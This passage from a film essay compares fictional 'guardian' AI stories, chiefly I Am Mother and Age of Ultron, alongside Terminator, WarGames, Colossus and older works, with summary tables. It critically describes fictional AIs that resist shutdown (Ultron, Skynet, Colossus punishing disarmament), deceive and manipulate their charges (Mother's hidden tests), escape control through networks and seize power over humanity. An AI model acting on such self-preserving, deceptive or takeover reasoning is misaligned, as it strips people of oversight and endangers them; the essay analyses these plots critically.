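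The exam is hidden in a similar way, since Daughter and the audience take it for an ordinary school test. In the finished film it is largely psychological, and Travis lists some of the pictures shown on the screen, including animals, a human baby, the Virgin Mary and Christ on the cross. In Green's draft it starts with a paper on freezing and thawing embryos, followed by a true-or-false personality questionnaire and a fitness test on a rowing machine. Mother tells Daughter that the exam tests Mother's competence more than Daughter's, which sounds like reassurance for a nervous pupil. Daughter passes with 93 per cent, and as a reward Mother lets her choose the embryo that will become her brother.

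Daughter learns the truth when she searches the laboratory at night. In the draft, her own file is numbered 03, and she finds file 02, which belongs to a blonde, green-eyed girl of seven who scored 58 per cent. The top sheet is marked as failed, and the folder's spine reads "PROJECT ABORTED". Daughter goes to the incinerator, where she has watched Mother burn a cockroach Daughter had caught (a mouse in the film), and pulls a child's jawbone out of the ash. Mother killed the girl for the same reason it killed everybody else. It later calls the deaths of the earlier children "unfortunate" and tells Daughter that she is "the product of their sacrifice". The doctor in the lesson could at least choose whether to give up his own organs, but the girl was given no choice.

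The finished film also gives the viewer a clue that the draft doesn't have. After the opening scenes of a growing child, a caption gives the time since the extinction as 13,867 days, which is about 38 years. Daughter is a teenager, so she can't have been the first baby, and the little girls in the opening aren't all the same girl. Andy Nelson, a host of TruStory FM's podcast *The Next Reel*, did the sum while watching and knew something was wrong. His co-host, Pete Wright, didn't think about the number until the file turned up. Days hide the gap better than years would, and Nelson thinks this was intentional.

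### The stranger, and why Mother tortures her

Mother treats the stranger the way it treats the failed child, except that it still has a use for her. The robot that tracks her down at the end suggests that she has survived this long only because she had a purpose. Then it shuts the door of the shipping container where she lives. TV Tropes interprets that purpose as a test, in which Mother steered the stranger, who was wounded, to the bunker to see whether Daughter would help her.

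Some viewers go further and think the stranger is the first child. On TruStory FM, Nelson infers this from the 38 years, the missing file 01 and the stranger's story of growing up among survivors who found her as a baby. When Reed asked about the resemblance between Swank and Clara Rugaard, who plays Daughter, Sputore said there was an interesting conversation to have but he wanted to avoid spoilers. His answer strongly hints at the theory but doesn't confirm it. If the theory is right, the woman who opposes Mother was also its first pupil, whom Mother discarded and later found a use for.

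The twist fits poorly with an earlier scene, in which Mother drives a metal finger into the stranger's wound when she won't say where the other survivors are. Mother has apparently known where the stranger was for years, controls every robot on the surface and could follow her home, so it's hard to see why it would need to torture her to find them.

The torture is already in Green's draft, where it makes sense because nothing indicates that Mother has been keeping the stranger alive. The stranger is a survivor who turns up at the door, and Mother wants to find the rest. The draft also has the final visit, but the robot doesn't mention a purpose. So after February 2016, the writers probably added the idea that the stranger was useful and kept the torture scene from the older plot.

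There are a few ways to make the story consistent. Mother might have known about this one woman without knowing whether anyone was left in the mines the woman talks about. It might have wanted Daughter to hear the screams and choose a side, though in the draft it has just locked her in the laboratory, where she can do little about them. Or Mother might decide on the "purpose" afterwards, when an accident has worked out well. This fits the torture best, but it weakens TV Tropes' claim that everything in the film is part of Mother's plan. Sputore wouldn't necessarily mind the argument. He told Pearson that he likes films that don't tie everything up, and told Lines that some things were left unclear so that people could trade theories on Reddit.

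### Who is in charge at the end

Daughter's bargain with Mother looks like a human taking back control, especially in the draft. In that version, Daughter has already shot Mother once when she asks to raise the embryos alone. Mother stammers that it can't leave her alone, and Daughter threatens to "pull the plug on all this", meaning the embryos. Mother looks at her for a long time before giving way, and seems reluctant to do so.

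The finished film makes Mother's surrender much harder to believe. Daughter returns to find a crowd of armed robots outside the bunker, and they stand aside together when she demands to see Mother. While she and Mother talk, the robots cut through the airlock behind her. They stop when Mother approves of her choice, according to TV Tropes. Mother tells Daughter that she will know where to look if she ever needs Mother. Mother inhabits all of the robots, so it loses only one body when it is shot.

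The handover to Daughter appears to complete Mother's plan. Mother gives up the job of raising children, which it has been training Daughter to take over since she was born. It keeps the robots, the farms and the plants that are making the air breathable, while Daughter gets a bunker, a baby and a store of embryos. If Mother judged the children she raised to be cruel, nothing in the story suggests that Daughter could stop it from starting again.

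Sputore's own account is more cheerful. He told Lines that the ending was "not particularly ambiguous" in his mind. Daughter begins as a girl who believes what she is told, learns to decide for herself what is right, and is the Mother of the title by the end. This can be true while Mother still runs the planet, because he is describing Daughter's character, not who controls the robots. But Mother wanted a person like that, because an obedient girl would have been no use as the founder of a better humanity. Even Daughter's rebellion therefore counts as a good result for Mother, and nothing Daughter could do in that room, short of failing to care about her brother, would show that she had escaped the plan.

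### Parents, religion and the unborn

Several critics read the film as a story about families. The Spool's *I Am Mother Review* describes a story about manipulation between mothers and daughters, with a high-tech version of the impossible standards that parents set. This reading explains the gentle voice, the exams and Daughter's guilt about lying better than any theory about machines does, but it explains the extinction less well. A student reviewer in Duke Chronicle's *Sundance 2019* (2019) treats the family as a metaphor, with people as the children of the technology that feeds and informs them. The same article reports Sputore's remark, after the premiere, that robots will either save humanity from its existential troubles or "expedite" them, though Mother would see itself as having done both.

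Ramji (2019), in a review for the *Journal of Religion & Film*, sees a contest between religion and ethics, which ethics wins. The stranger prays, keeps crosses in her container and tells Daughter that there is no sin in looking out for yourself. Daughter, whom Mother has taught ethics but no religion, goes back for her brother. Ramji concludes that religion is a problem in the film because it lets people be selfish. The film does show this contrast, but the comparison is unfair because the stranger has spent years hiding from machines that kill people on sight, while Daughter has had food, safety and a private tutor. Sputore himself told Wixson that neither woman can be blamed for behaving as her conditions require. The stranger is also right about the robots, and Mother, who teaches Daughter ethics, has killed nearly everyone on Earth. Ramji does end by asking how many children Mother killed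 to get one it approved of.

In Ramji's account, Mother learned from Kant that it had to destroy its creators to elevate them. Travis thinks that Mother follows Bentham and that Daughter, whatever she says in class, behaves more like a Kantian. Travis's reading is more convincing. Kant says we must treat the humanity in each person as an end and never merely as a means, but Mother keeps a woman alive only as long as she is useful. Ramji's account might work as a description of how a machine could misread Kant, if it took "humanity" to be a quality to perfect and overlooked that he places it in each person.

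Travis, a Christian writer, is mainly interested in the embryos. The film shows them at about twelve weeks, with tiny limbs and faces, and Daughter calls them her brothers and sisters before any of them is born. Travis takes this as support, perhaps unintended, for the belief that a human being has full value from conception. She stops short of the ending to avoid spoilers, so she doesn't address the fact that the character who looks after the unborn most carefully also killed people already born. This doesn't contradict Travis's belief, since anyone who holds that every human life has equal value from the start has every reason to condemn Mother. Mother doesn't share that belief. It protects the embryos for what they might become, and it killed the girl in file 02, who had once been an embryo herself.

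## Age of Ultron: a peace program that targets people

Mother spends decades on its plan, whereas Ultron decides to kill the Avengers within hours of starting up. Gemma tells M3GAN what to do in one sentence, but no scene shows anyone giving Ultron an order, so it has to work out its mandate from a description, a recording and whatever it finds on the internet.

### What Stark is afraid of

The film opens with a raid on a base in Sokovia, a fictional Eastern European country, where a commander named Strucker has been experimenting with Loki's sceptre. Loki, the villain of *The Avengers* (2012), used it to control people's minds while he brought an alien army to New York. Stark ended that invasion by carrying a nuclear missile through a portal into space, where he saw how many more aliens were waiting.

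At the base, Wanda Maximoff, who has gained psychic powers from the sceptre, gives Tony Stark a vision of his friends dead and a larger invasion heading for Earth. She then lets him take the sceptre, hoping that his fear will make him build something that will be his undoing, according to Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki's *Avengers*, a fan-written account of the film. Stark's judgement of the threat therefore comes partly from an enemy, before any machine has judged a threat. The danger is real, though, and the aliens return in *Avengers: Infinity War* (2018).

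Stark has a squad of unmanned armoured suits, the Iron Legion, run by his AI assistant J.A.R.V.I.S., and he once planned a more capable program, Ultron, that would let the suits defend the Earth by themselves. According to *Ultron*, Marvel's page on the character, the robots are meant to deal with cataclysmic threats so that nobody needs the Avengers. Stark invites Banner to imagine drinking margaritas on a beach without worrying about turning into the Hulk, the monster he becomes when angry. Like Gemma, Stark wants a machine to take over a duty that is wearing people out.

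Stark lacks a mind to run the program until he examines the gem in the sceptre. Zhangyue's *Chapter 05*, part of a novelisation of the film on a Chinese e-book site, follows the scene closely, though some of the wording differs from the dialogue on screen. Stark displays the structure of J.A.R.V.I.S. as a pattern of light beside the gem's, which has hundreds of connected points for every one in J.A.R.V.I.S. Banner thinks the gem's pattern looks like neurons firing. Stark asks him to picture a world where the next aliens to arrive can't get in. Banner replies, "Then the only people threatening the world would be people."

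Banner means it as a dry joke, and Stark changes the subject, but it raises the question they most needed to answer. They are designing a guardian against aliens, and neither says what the guardian should do about dangerous humans, if anything.

### A start with nobody watching

Thor is due to take the sceptre back to his own world in three days, and J.A.R.V.I.S. can't copy a structure as dense as the one in the gem. Stark therefore wants to start at once without telling anyone else on the team, because there is no time for a debate and he doesn't want to hear that man was not meant to meddle. Shmoop's study guide *Avengers* quotes him as seeing "a suit of armor around the world". Banner says it sounds like a cold world, but he helps.

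The first attempts all fail. Stark leaves J.A.R.V.I.S. to run variations while he gets ready for a party, so no human is in the laboratory when one works.

When Ultron wakes, it politely asks what this is. J.A.R.V.I.S. identifies it as Ultron, "a global peace-keeping initiative designed by Mr. Stark", and says that the trigger for the awakening is unknown. Ultron finds it strange to have no body. It looks up Stark, then the Avengers, and describes itself as a program created to help them. J.A.R.V.I.S. decides that Ultron is malfunctioning and suggests a shutdown. Ultron plays a recording of Stark saying "Peace in our time", runs through images of war faster and faster, and says that this is too much. When J.A.R.V.I.S. calls its intentions hostile, Ultron answers that it is here to help and tears J.A.R.V.I.S. apart.

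J.A.R.V.I.S. notices the problem almost immediately but can't do anything about it because it has lost access to the mainframe. It can't usefully raise the alarm either, since it has to ask Ultron to allow it to contact Stark. Rogers, the Avengers' leader, says afterwards that J.A.R.V.I.S. was the first line of defence and would have shut Ultron down. Stark hadn't set up a second line of defence. A person in the room with a power switch might have been enough at that stage, since Ultron had no body yet and had only just started to look around.

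### From the Avengers to everybody

Ultron builds a body from damaged Iron Legion parts and walks in at the end of the party. It calls the Avengers killers, mentions having had to kill "the other guy", and plays back Stark's remark about the suit of armour. Romanoff, the team's spy, asks about its mission, and it answers "Peace in our time". After a fight, it tells the Avengers that they mean well but want to protect the world without letting it change, and asks how humanity can be saved if it isn't allowed to evolve. It says the only path to peace is "the Avengers' extinction". Thor smashes the body, but Ultron has already escaped through the internet.

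As the team argues about what it heard, in both the film and Zhangyue's *Chapter 08*, Romanoff says that Ultron wants them dead, and Rogers corrects her, because the word was "extinct". That is an odd word for half a dozen people, and may be an early hint that Ultron is thinking about a species. Fans disagree on when the wider plan begins, and the dialogue fits either version. In the wiki's account of the film, Ultron decides at once to eradicate humanity, while in Marvel Cinematic Universe Wiki's *Attack on Avengers Tower*, it convinces itself that the Avengers stand in the way of peace.

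Ultron next kills Strucker in his prison cell and writes "peace" on the wall in blood. The wiki describes the murder as bait for the Avengers. In the film, Romanoff thinks it is a smokescreen, since Ultron has just made a speech and has no need to send a message, and the team finds that their files on Strucker are gone. Ultron is hiding a lead to Ulysses Klaue, an arms dealer with a stock of vibranium, a rare metal. The killing protects nobody and, like M3GAN's murders in the lift, serves the mandate only by helping the machine carry on.

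Ultron also recruits Wanda and her brother Pietro, whose parents died when a shell made by Stark's company hit their home. When Wanda asks whether Ultron has come to end the Avengers, it says it has come to save the world, "but also, yeah". The twins want revenge on Stark and don't ask what saving the world involves.

In Seoul, the twins Wanda and Pietro learn that Ultron plans to kill everybody. Ultron has taken over the mind of Helen Cho, a scientist who can grow artificial tissue, and makes her build it a better body. When its mind starts moving into the organic body, Wanda can read it, and she sees everybody dead. Ultron disputes this, telling the twins, in lines that Shmoop quotes, that the human race "will have every opportunity to improve". Pietro asks what happens if people don't, and Ultron says, "Ask Noah." The twins change sides after it talks about the asteroids that ended earlier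 ages of life and says there is no room for the weak.

Noah's family survived the flood, so Ultron's reference to him suggests that at this point it has in mind a disaster that kills nearly everyone and leaves a better remnant, which is close to Mother's plan. Then the Avengers steal the new body. Ultron complains to Romanoff, now its prisoner, that people would have looked to the sky and seen hope and mercy, and will look up in horror instead. During the final battle it promises that the only thing left living will be metal, which leaves no people to evolve. Ultron's stated aim gets worse at least twice, each time just after it meets resistance. But wounded pride can't be the whole reason, because Wanda saw annihilation before the theft.

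Ultron uses a machine built with the vibranium to lift much of Sokovia's capital into the sky. If the city falls from high enough, it will hit the Earth like a meteor. The Avengers could blow it up in the air, but people are still on it. Romanoff points out that if the choice is between everyone up there and everyone below, the arithmetic is simple. Rogers refuses to leave while one civilian remains. Both are ready to die with the city, which is a more serious answer to Ultron than any of the speeches. They never have to choose, because Nick Fury, a former spy chief, arrives with a flying aircraft carrier and evacuates the people.

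### "Peace in our time"

Stark says "peace in our time" once, while the gem's data is loading, and adds, "Imagine that." Most viewers will connect the phrase with Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister. In September 1938 he met Hitler at Munich, where Britain, France and Italy agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia, without giving the Czechoslovak government a seat at the talks. Chamberlain also brought home a statement, signed by Hitler and himself, of their two peoples' wish never to go to war with each other again. On 30 September he told a crowd in Downing Street that he believed it was "peace for our time". People usually remember this as "in our time", probably because the Anglican prayer book has "Give peace in our time, O Lord".

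German troops entered the Sudetenland the next day and Prague the following March, and Britain went to war on 3 September 1939. Since then, the phrase has stood for a peace announced too early. Rogers is a veteran of the war that followed.

The parallel with Chamberlain is limited, because he hoped to keep the peace by giving way, whereas Stark wants a defence so strong that nobody can attack. A critic of Munich might well have approved of Stark. Both men are confident, and both leave out the people most affected. The Czechoslovaks had no say in what happened to their border, and nobody on Earth, including the rest of the Avengers, gets a say in whether a machine should guard the planet.

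Stark wants a peace in which no attack gets through and the people doing the fighting can stop. When he and Rogers quarrel at the farmhouse where the team is hiding, Stark argues that they fight so that they can end the fight and go home. Rogers replies that every time someone tries to win a war before it starts, innocent people die. Stark takes for granted that people will be alive to enjoy the peace.

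Ultron gets the phrase without any of this. It has the recording, J.A.R.V.I.S.'s description of a peace-keeping program and many pictures of war. From these alone, peace looks like the absence of war, and people look like the cause of war. The Avengers seem the most obvious obstacle because they appear in so many of the pictures. This is bad reasoning, since firefighters also appear at many fires, but a newcomer could make the same mistake with a lot of footage and no one to ask. Ultron has just destroyed the one program that was answering its questions.

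Ultron's reasoning extends easily from there to everyone else. If peace is only the absence of fighting, an empty planet is at peace, and it would also satisfy Mother's version of Bentham's utilitarianism. Disney+'s *Marvel Studios' Avengers* puts "world peace" in quotation marks because Ultron plans to achieve it through mass extinction.

Ultron doesn't stick to this definition. When Thor tells it in Klaue's shipyard that anyone who believes in peace should let the Avengers keep it, Ultron replies that he is confusing peace with quiet. That distinction is a reason to reject Ultron's own plan, because a dead planet would only be quiet. Presumably Ultron wants a world that changes and improves, which fits what it said about evolution at the party. But then peace is no longer its goal, and it just likes repeating Stark's phrase.

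### A bad goal, an alien mind or a copy of Stark

After the party, Cho asks why a program that Stark built is trying to kill them. Whedon gives at least three answers in the script and never chooses between them.

Most of the waking scene suggests that Stark stated the goal badly, or not at all. Ultron knows that its purpose is peace but doesn't know what that excludes, and it thinks it is helping. Godwin (2015) takes this view in *Building Ultron*, a post on a website about the brain, where he describes Ultron as seizing on a directive to protect the planet as "a green light to justify human extinction". Marvel later used the same idea in a 2021 episode of the animated series *What If...?*, in which Ultron gets the body it wanted and kills nearly everyone on Earth with nuclear missiles. With its mission complete there, it sets off to bring peace to other planets.

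This explanation fits poorly with a scene near the end of the 2015 film. Ultron accuses Stark of stalling to save the people in the city. When Stark answers that this is the mission and asks whether it has forgotten, Ultron says that it has moved beyond his mission and is free. By then it knows what Stark meant and doesn't care, so it hasn't merely misunderstood its instructions. Its fondness for the song about having no strings from Disney's *Pinocchio* (1940) suggests the same thing. Misunderstanding also hardly explains why Ultron destroys J.A.R.V.I.S. before it has any plan for the world, an attack that Banner attributes to rage rather than strategy.

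Perhaps, then, a hostile mind came with the sceptre. The structure in the gem seems to be thinking before Stark does anything to it. He later insists that they "weren't even close to an interface", and J.A.R.V.I.S., who ran the tests, can't explain the awakening either. The team later learns that the gem is the Mind Stone, one of six objects of enormous power, and Thor says that the twins' abilities, the visions and Ultron all come from it. Shmoop's *Ultron (James Spader)* describes an alien force that had been locked inside the stone, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says the sceptre's intelligence has its own mission. If so, Stark is to blame for activating something he had been told nothing about, and his wording hardly matters.

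But the being that wakes up in the laboratory doesn't behave like an invader with a mission. It says please, is confused and then upset, and becomes violent only after the war footage and the suggestion that it should be shut down. The stone also produces Vision, who is gentle. Tom Hiddleston, who plays Loki, had a scene in the film as part of Thor's vision, and in The A.V. Club's *Avengers* he recalls that test audiences took his presence to mean that Loki was controlling Ultron. Whedon and the producer Kevin Feige cut the scene because it was confusing people. They evidently didn't want Loki, the sceptre's old owner, to be the explanation for Ultron.

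Marvel's page describes Ultron as "born out of the Mind Stone and Tony Stark's brain patterns", and TV Tropes' *Avengers* page calls it an AI based on him. No scene shows Stark copying his brain, so the on-screen evidence is Ultron's behaviour. It is sarcastic, shows off, loses its train of thought and jokes at bad moments. In the shipyard it tells Klaue to keep his friends rich and his enemies rich, and wait to find out which is which. Klaue recognises the saying as one of Stark's and says, "You're one of his." The comparison angers Ultron so much that it cuts off Klaue's arm, then apologises. When the Avengers arrive, Ultron jokes about omelettes, and Stark complains that it beat him to the joke by one second.

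Ultron resembles Stark in more than its jokes. It works in secret, builds ever better suits of armour, and thinks threats should be dealt with by striking first. It also repeats his mistake by making a more advanced being that turns against it. Wanda makes the connection after she leaves Ultron, telling Rogers that it can't distinguish saving the world from destroying it and asking where he thinks it gets that.

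Wanda Maximoff has every reason to think badly of Stark, but her comparison of Ultron to him is unfair in one respect. Stark never wants to kill the people he is protecting. A faithful copy of him would have been reckless and hard to live with, but it probably would not have tried to drop a city. Ultron seems to have Stark's temperament without his attachments, since he has never met anybody. Stark has friends, and he carried the missile through the portal to save a city full of strangers.

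None of the three explanations is enough alone. The stone is needed to explain why Ultron has a mind at all, because Stark's program wasn't close to working. Stark's character explains Ultron's manner and his hatred of Stark, which a badly worded goal would not produce. The unstated goal explains why that hatred becomes a plan for world peace, and it makes this a guardian plot. Without the peace program, an angry mind with Stark's personality might still have attacked J.A.R.V.I.S. and the Avengers, but it would have had much less reason to concern itself with humanity.

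### Vision, made the same way

Stark's remedy is to create another artificial being by uploading J.A.R.V.I.S. into the body that the Avengers took from Ultron. He has found that J.A.R.V.I.S. survived by scattering itself across the internet, and that it has been keeping Ultron away from the world's nuclear launch codes by constantly changing them. It had lost its memory but kept its protocols, so it went on guarding people without knowing what it was. Stark thinks Ultron attacked J.A.R.V.I.S. out of fear of what it could do.

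Banner protests that this is where it all went wrong, but as before, he helps Stark anyway and they don't ask the team. Rogers and the twins arrive and try to stop them by force. Thor ends the fight by striking the body with lightning, because he has seen the stone in a vision and believes they need it. The being that climbs out, soon known as Vision, has the stone in its forehead and says it is neither Ultron nor J.A.R.V.I.S.

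Vision and Ultron share the stone, the two makers, the secrecy and a body that Ultron designed. The main addition in Vision is J.A.R.V.I.S., which has years of experience working for particular people. Vision also isn't given a mandate to protect the world. The comparison counts against the idea that the stone is simply evil, but it can't separate the other explanations, because J.A.R.V.I.S. is also Stark's work and Whedon changes the personality and the mandate at once.

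When Rogers asks whether Vision is on their side, Vision replies that it isn't that simple and that it is on the side of life. It doesn't want to kill Ultron, who is unique and in pain, but that pain will spread over the Earth, so Ultron must be destroyed. Like the other guardians, Vision judges something to be a threat and turns to violence. Here, though, the danger is already present rather than predicted, and Vision makes its case to the people it is working with, telling them that none of them can destroy Ultron without the others. It also admits that it might be a monster and wouldn't know. In a passage that Shmoop quotes, it says, "So there may be no way to make you trust me."

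Then Vision picks up Thor's hammer and hands it to him. Only someone worthy can lift the hammer, and the audience has already watched most of the Avengers fail. Whedon uses a magic object to solve the film's hardest problem, which is whether to trust the new mind. An engineer who builds one has no comparable test. Near the end, Stark and Rogers joke about whether the test even applies to machines, since a lift could raise the hammer without being worthy.

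The film comes closest to explaining the difference in the last conversation between the two machines. Ultron, down to one damaged body, says that Stark "asked for a savior, and settled for a slave", a line Shmoop takes as a jibe at J.A.R.V.I.S. Vision suggests that they are both disappointments. It says humans are odd because they think order and chaos are opposites and try to control what won't be controlled, but that there is grace in their failings, which Ultron missed. When Ultron shouts that humans are doomed, Vision agrees, but says that a thing isn't beautiful because it lasts and that it is a privilege to be among them.

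Ultron and Vision both think humanity is likely to destroy itself. Ultron, like Mother, concludes that such a species has to be replaced or put right. Vision sees no reason to hurt anybody, because it values people as they are. That answer is attractive but may be incomplete for a guardian, since a protector this calm about doom might not do much to prevent it, although Vision does fight hard to save the city. It is also hard to turn into an instruction. Stark didn't tell Vision to find grace in human failings and wouldn't have known how to.

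Vision's success proves little about the method, because Stark and Banner used nearly the same one to make Ultron, who tried to end the human race. They worked in secret both times. Given what he knew, Rogers was right to try to stop them from creating Vision. Ventura, in *Avengers*, a film column in *Philosophy Now*, sees Vision as technology called in to deal with runaway technology.

### Ultron before and after the film

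The writer Roy Thomas and the artist John Buscema introduced Ultron in Marvel's *Avengers* comics in 1968, first in disguise in issue 54 and then under its own name in issue 55. Hank Pym, a scientist and founding Avenger, builds the robot using his own brain patterns. It develops a mind of its own, rebels, hypnotises Pym into forgetting that it exists, and rebuilds itself several times. Then it creates Vision as a weapon against the Avengers, but Vision joins them. The copied mind and the rebellious successor were there from the start, but nobody in that story asks Ultron to protect anyone, and the robot hates its maker much as a resentful son might.

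The film-makers replaced Pym partly for practical reasons. Reactor, a science-fiction magazine, notes that a separate film about Ant-Man, Pym's superhero identity, was already in development, and that an inventor with an AI in his armour is a more plausible maker of Ultron than a biochemist. The wiki quotes Whedon as wanting the origin to come more directly from Avengers the audience already knew. Making Stark the creator brought his history as an arms manufacturer and his fear of invasion into the story, and with them the protective mandate. The film takes only its title from *Age of Ultron*, a 2013 comic-book series. In that story, heroes travel back in time and kill Pym before he can build the robot, which makes the world worse. They then undo the killing, and Ultron is defeated through a back door that Pym installs when he creates it, which Stark's Ultron does not have.

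Ultron, again played by James Spader, is due to return in *VisionQuest*, a Disney+ series scheduled to start on 14 October 2026. Its hero is the Vision that government scientists rebuilt in *WandaVision* (2021) after the original died in *Infinity War*. Advance descriptions suggest a different role for Ultron than in 2015, as a confined, witty and partly sympathetic character. As of 7 October, it is not yet known whether the series ends with Ultron reformed, destroyed or again a threat to people.

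Ultron was already witty in *Age of Ultron*, but its confinement is new. In the 2015 film it could leave any broken body through the internet until Vision shut it out. A sympathetic Ultron has a precedent in the comics, where the twelfth model makes peace with Pym and helps to save his life. *M3GAN 2.0* also tried to make its killer sympathetic and ran into a difficulty that *VisionQuest* will share, which is that a machine has good reason to be charming when it wants to be let out.

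## What changed from the Cold War films

Writers often compare the three films with *The Terminator* (1984), as Film Colossus does for *M3GAN*. Ventura thinks *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* might have warned Stark in *Age of Ultron* that the machine sooner or later concludes it can save the planet only by subjugating or destroying humanity. That describes Ultron well, but the machine in *The Terminator* tries to save only itself. A 1947 magazine story and a 1970 film that few people saw in cinemas are much closer to the recent films.

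### Skynet and the computer in *WarGames*

In James Cameron's *The Terminator*, the soldier Kyle Reese travels back from 2029 to protect Sarah Connor, whose son will lead the human resistance. He tells her that the company Cyberdyne Systems built Skynet for the American military, which trusted it to run everything. Skynet became intelligent and began to see all people as a threat, including those on its own side. Reese never says what they threatened. If he means the United States, Skynet is a guardian that could no longer tell who the enemy was, but if he means Skynet itself, the defence job only explains how it got the missiles.

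In Cameron's sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), Skynet's mandate doesn't explain whom it kills. When Skynet becomes self-aware, its operators panic and try to shut it down. It then fires missiles at Russia, knowing that the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies at home. Any machine that had missiles and feared being switched off might have done the same, whatever its job.

*WarGames* (1983), directed by John Badham, isn't a guardian plot either, because its computer is trying to win a game and never judges that anybody endangers the people it is supposed to defend. After a drill in which 22 per cent of missile crews fail to launch, the American military takes the crews out of the silos and hands the job to the computer. David Lightman, a teenager, breaks into it, thinking he has found a games company, and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer goes on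 playing after he disconnects and tries to launch real missiles. It gives up before anyone dies, after simulating every kind of nuclear war and finding that nobody wins any of them.

### Three older guardians

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of the magazine Astounding Science Fiction. In the story, Underhill sells clumsy household androids in the small town of Two Rivers, until a rival, the Humanoid Institute, opens there. Its small black robots exist "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", a rule they call the Prime Directive. They offer free home trials with no down payment. One of them asks Underhill to sign over his property. When he says he would rather run his own business and look after himself, it tells him that the Prime Directive makes this impossible. When he drives through a red light, a humanoid catches up with him and politely explains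 that driving is much too dangerous for people.

Stoddard (2006), in *Perfect Servants*, an essay on Williamson and Isaac Asimov, notes that the humanoids won't let Underhill's wife cook, because kitchens have sharp tools and hot surfaces. She can't read novels, because they are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who resist, and those people are happy afterwards. Sledge, the old inventor who lodges above Underhill's garage, designed the humanoids after a war destroyed his planet, and has been running from them for nearly fifty years. He tries to destroy their central brain and fails, and they operate on him too. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of the book that reprints the story with its sequel, says the robots enforce their rule "gently, impartially, and implacably".

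Williamson said in a 1991 interview that the story came from the fear people felt in the first years after Hiroshima, when well-meant inventions looked as if they might end in disaster. Much later he noticed another source in his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him too long in a crib that his father had built. He remembered feeling overprotected by "people whom I couldn't hate because I loved them". Daughter is in a similar position in *I Am Mother*, as is Cady for part of *M3GAN*.

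*The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951), directed by Robert Wise, is harder to classify. Klaatu, a visitor from space, lands in Washington with a huge robot called Gort. A soldier shoots Klaatu, Gort starts melting weapons, and Klaatu calls it off. In his final speech, Klaatu says the planets he represents have given robots like Gort permanent power to punish aggression. "There must be security for all or no one is secure," he says, as quoted on TV Tropes' *The Day the Earth Stood Still* page. Earth may run its own affairs, but if it takes its wars into space, the robots will burn it to a cinder.

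In *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, Gort protects people by threatening them and kills two sentries on screen, so the film fits the definition of a guardian plot, but the film-makers approve of the arrangement. The Turner Classic Movies (TCM) page *The Day the Earth Stood Still* sums up the plot as a demand that Earth's leaders choose between peace and destruction. TCM's production notes connect the title to Klaatu's "non-violent power", which he shows by stopping the world's electricity for half an hour. Booker Horror's critical essay *The Day the Earth Stood Still* praises the film as a courageous statement in favour of international peace at the height of the Cold War. It was courageous, but the peace it proposes depends on a machine that nobody can overrule.

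Joseph Sargent's *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) has almost the same bargain and treats it as a catastrophe. Charles Forbin builds a computer under the Rocky Mountains to control the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies, which the President calls "the perfect defense system". Colossus immediately detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and asks to talk to it. When the two governments cut the connection, each machine launches a missile at the other's country. Colossus intercepts the Soviet missile, but the American one destroys an oil field and a town. The governments restore the connection, the machines merge, and Colossus orders the execution of the programmers who try to sabotage it.

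At the start, Colossus has to defend the Western world. By the end, it says, "The object in constructing me was to prevent war," as quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*, though a Strange Horizons reviewer remembers the line slightly differently. This change makes sense once Colossus merges with Guardian, because the two machines have orders to protect opposite sides and peace is about the only thing that satisfies both. But it also makes the Americans and Russians who want their weapons back the main danger.

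Colossus defends its killings with an argument similar to Mother's. In a speech quoted by TCM's *The Forbin Project*, it says that it had to destroy thousands of people to establish control and "to prevent the death of millions later on". This argument is better than Mother's because a nuclear war between the superpowers was a real possibility in 1970. But it is a poor excuse for the last killings, when Colossus sets off two warheads in their silos to punish an attempt to disarm it, because by then only Colossus can start a nuclear war.

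### The works side by side

The first table sets out what each machine has to do and with what, and the second how the story goes.

| Work | Who gives the mandate | Who is protected | The danger | What the machine controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "With Folded Hands" (1947) | Sledge, an inventor | Everybody | Any risk, and unhappiness | Work, property and homes |
| *The Day the Earth Stood Still* (1951) | A group of planets | All of them | Aggression | Enough force to burn a planet |
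| *Colossus* (1970) | The American government | The West, then humanity | Nuclear attack, then war as such | Missiles, cameras, phone lines |
| *WarGames* (1983) | The American military | The United States, in theory | A simulated Soviet attack | Missile launches, nearly |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | The American military | The United States, in theory | Everybody, as a threat to Skynet | The defence network, then armies of robots |
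| *Age of Ultron* (2015) | Stark, with Banner's help | The Earth | Aliens, then humanity | Robot bodies and a flying city |
| *I Am Mother* (2019) | Unclear | The species | Humanity as it is | Every robot, and the embryos |
| *M3GAN* (2022) | Gemma | Cady | Whatever hurts Cady | One body, later a smart home |

| Work | Bargains or kills | How control is lost | Who gets the blame | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
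| "With Folded Hands" | Neither; it takes over and operates on those who resist | Sledge made the robots proof against interference | Sledge | The machines |
| *The Day the Earth Stood Still* | Bargains, and kills two sentries | The planets gave it up on purpose | Earth's quarrelling leaders | Left open |
| *Colossus* | Both | The makers gave it up on purpose | Hardly anybody | The machine |
| *WarGames* | Neither | Switching it off would trigger a launch | The people who automated the silos | Everybody |
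| *The Terminator* | Kills | Skynet turns on its makers | Its makers | Sarah survives, but the war still lies ahead |
| *Age of Ultron* | Kills | Ultron escapes through the internet | Stark | The Avengers |
| *I Am Mother* | Kills, then bargains with Daughter | Nobody is left to have it | Mother | Mother, largely |
| *M3GAN* | Kills, and threatens Gemma | The doll makes itself its own primary user | Gemma | Cady and Gemma, for a while |

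Some table cells simplify a disagreement. The film-studies essay *Colossus*, on a University of Southern California site, has the American computer destroying the Soviet one, but in the film the two are announced to have become one. The essay also calls Forbin and his colleagues "markedly immune from punishment or blame". Nobody punishes them, but RetroZap's reviewer points out that Forbin blames himself for the deaths. The essay's closing idea, that Colossus had to destroy humanity to save it, fits Ultron better, because Colossus wants humanity alive and obedient.

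### Two films in between

Two films from the 2000s fall between the two periods and share features of both. Alex Proyas's *I, Robot* (2004) is set in Chicago in 2035, when the company U.S. Robotics is about to put a new robot into every home. All its machines obey Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey people, and the third requires it to protect itself, in each case only where the earlier laws allow.

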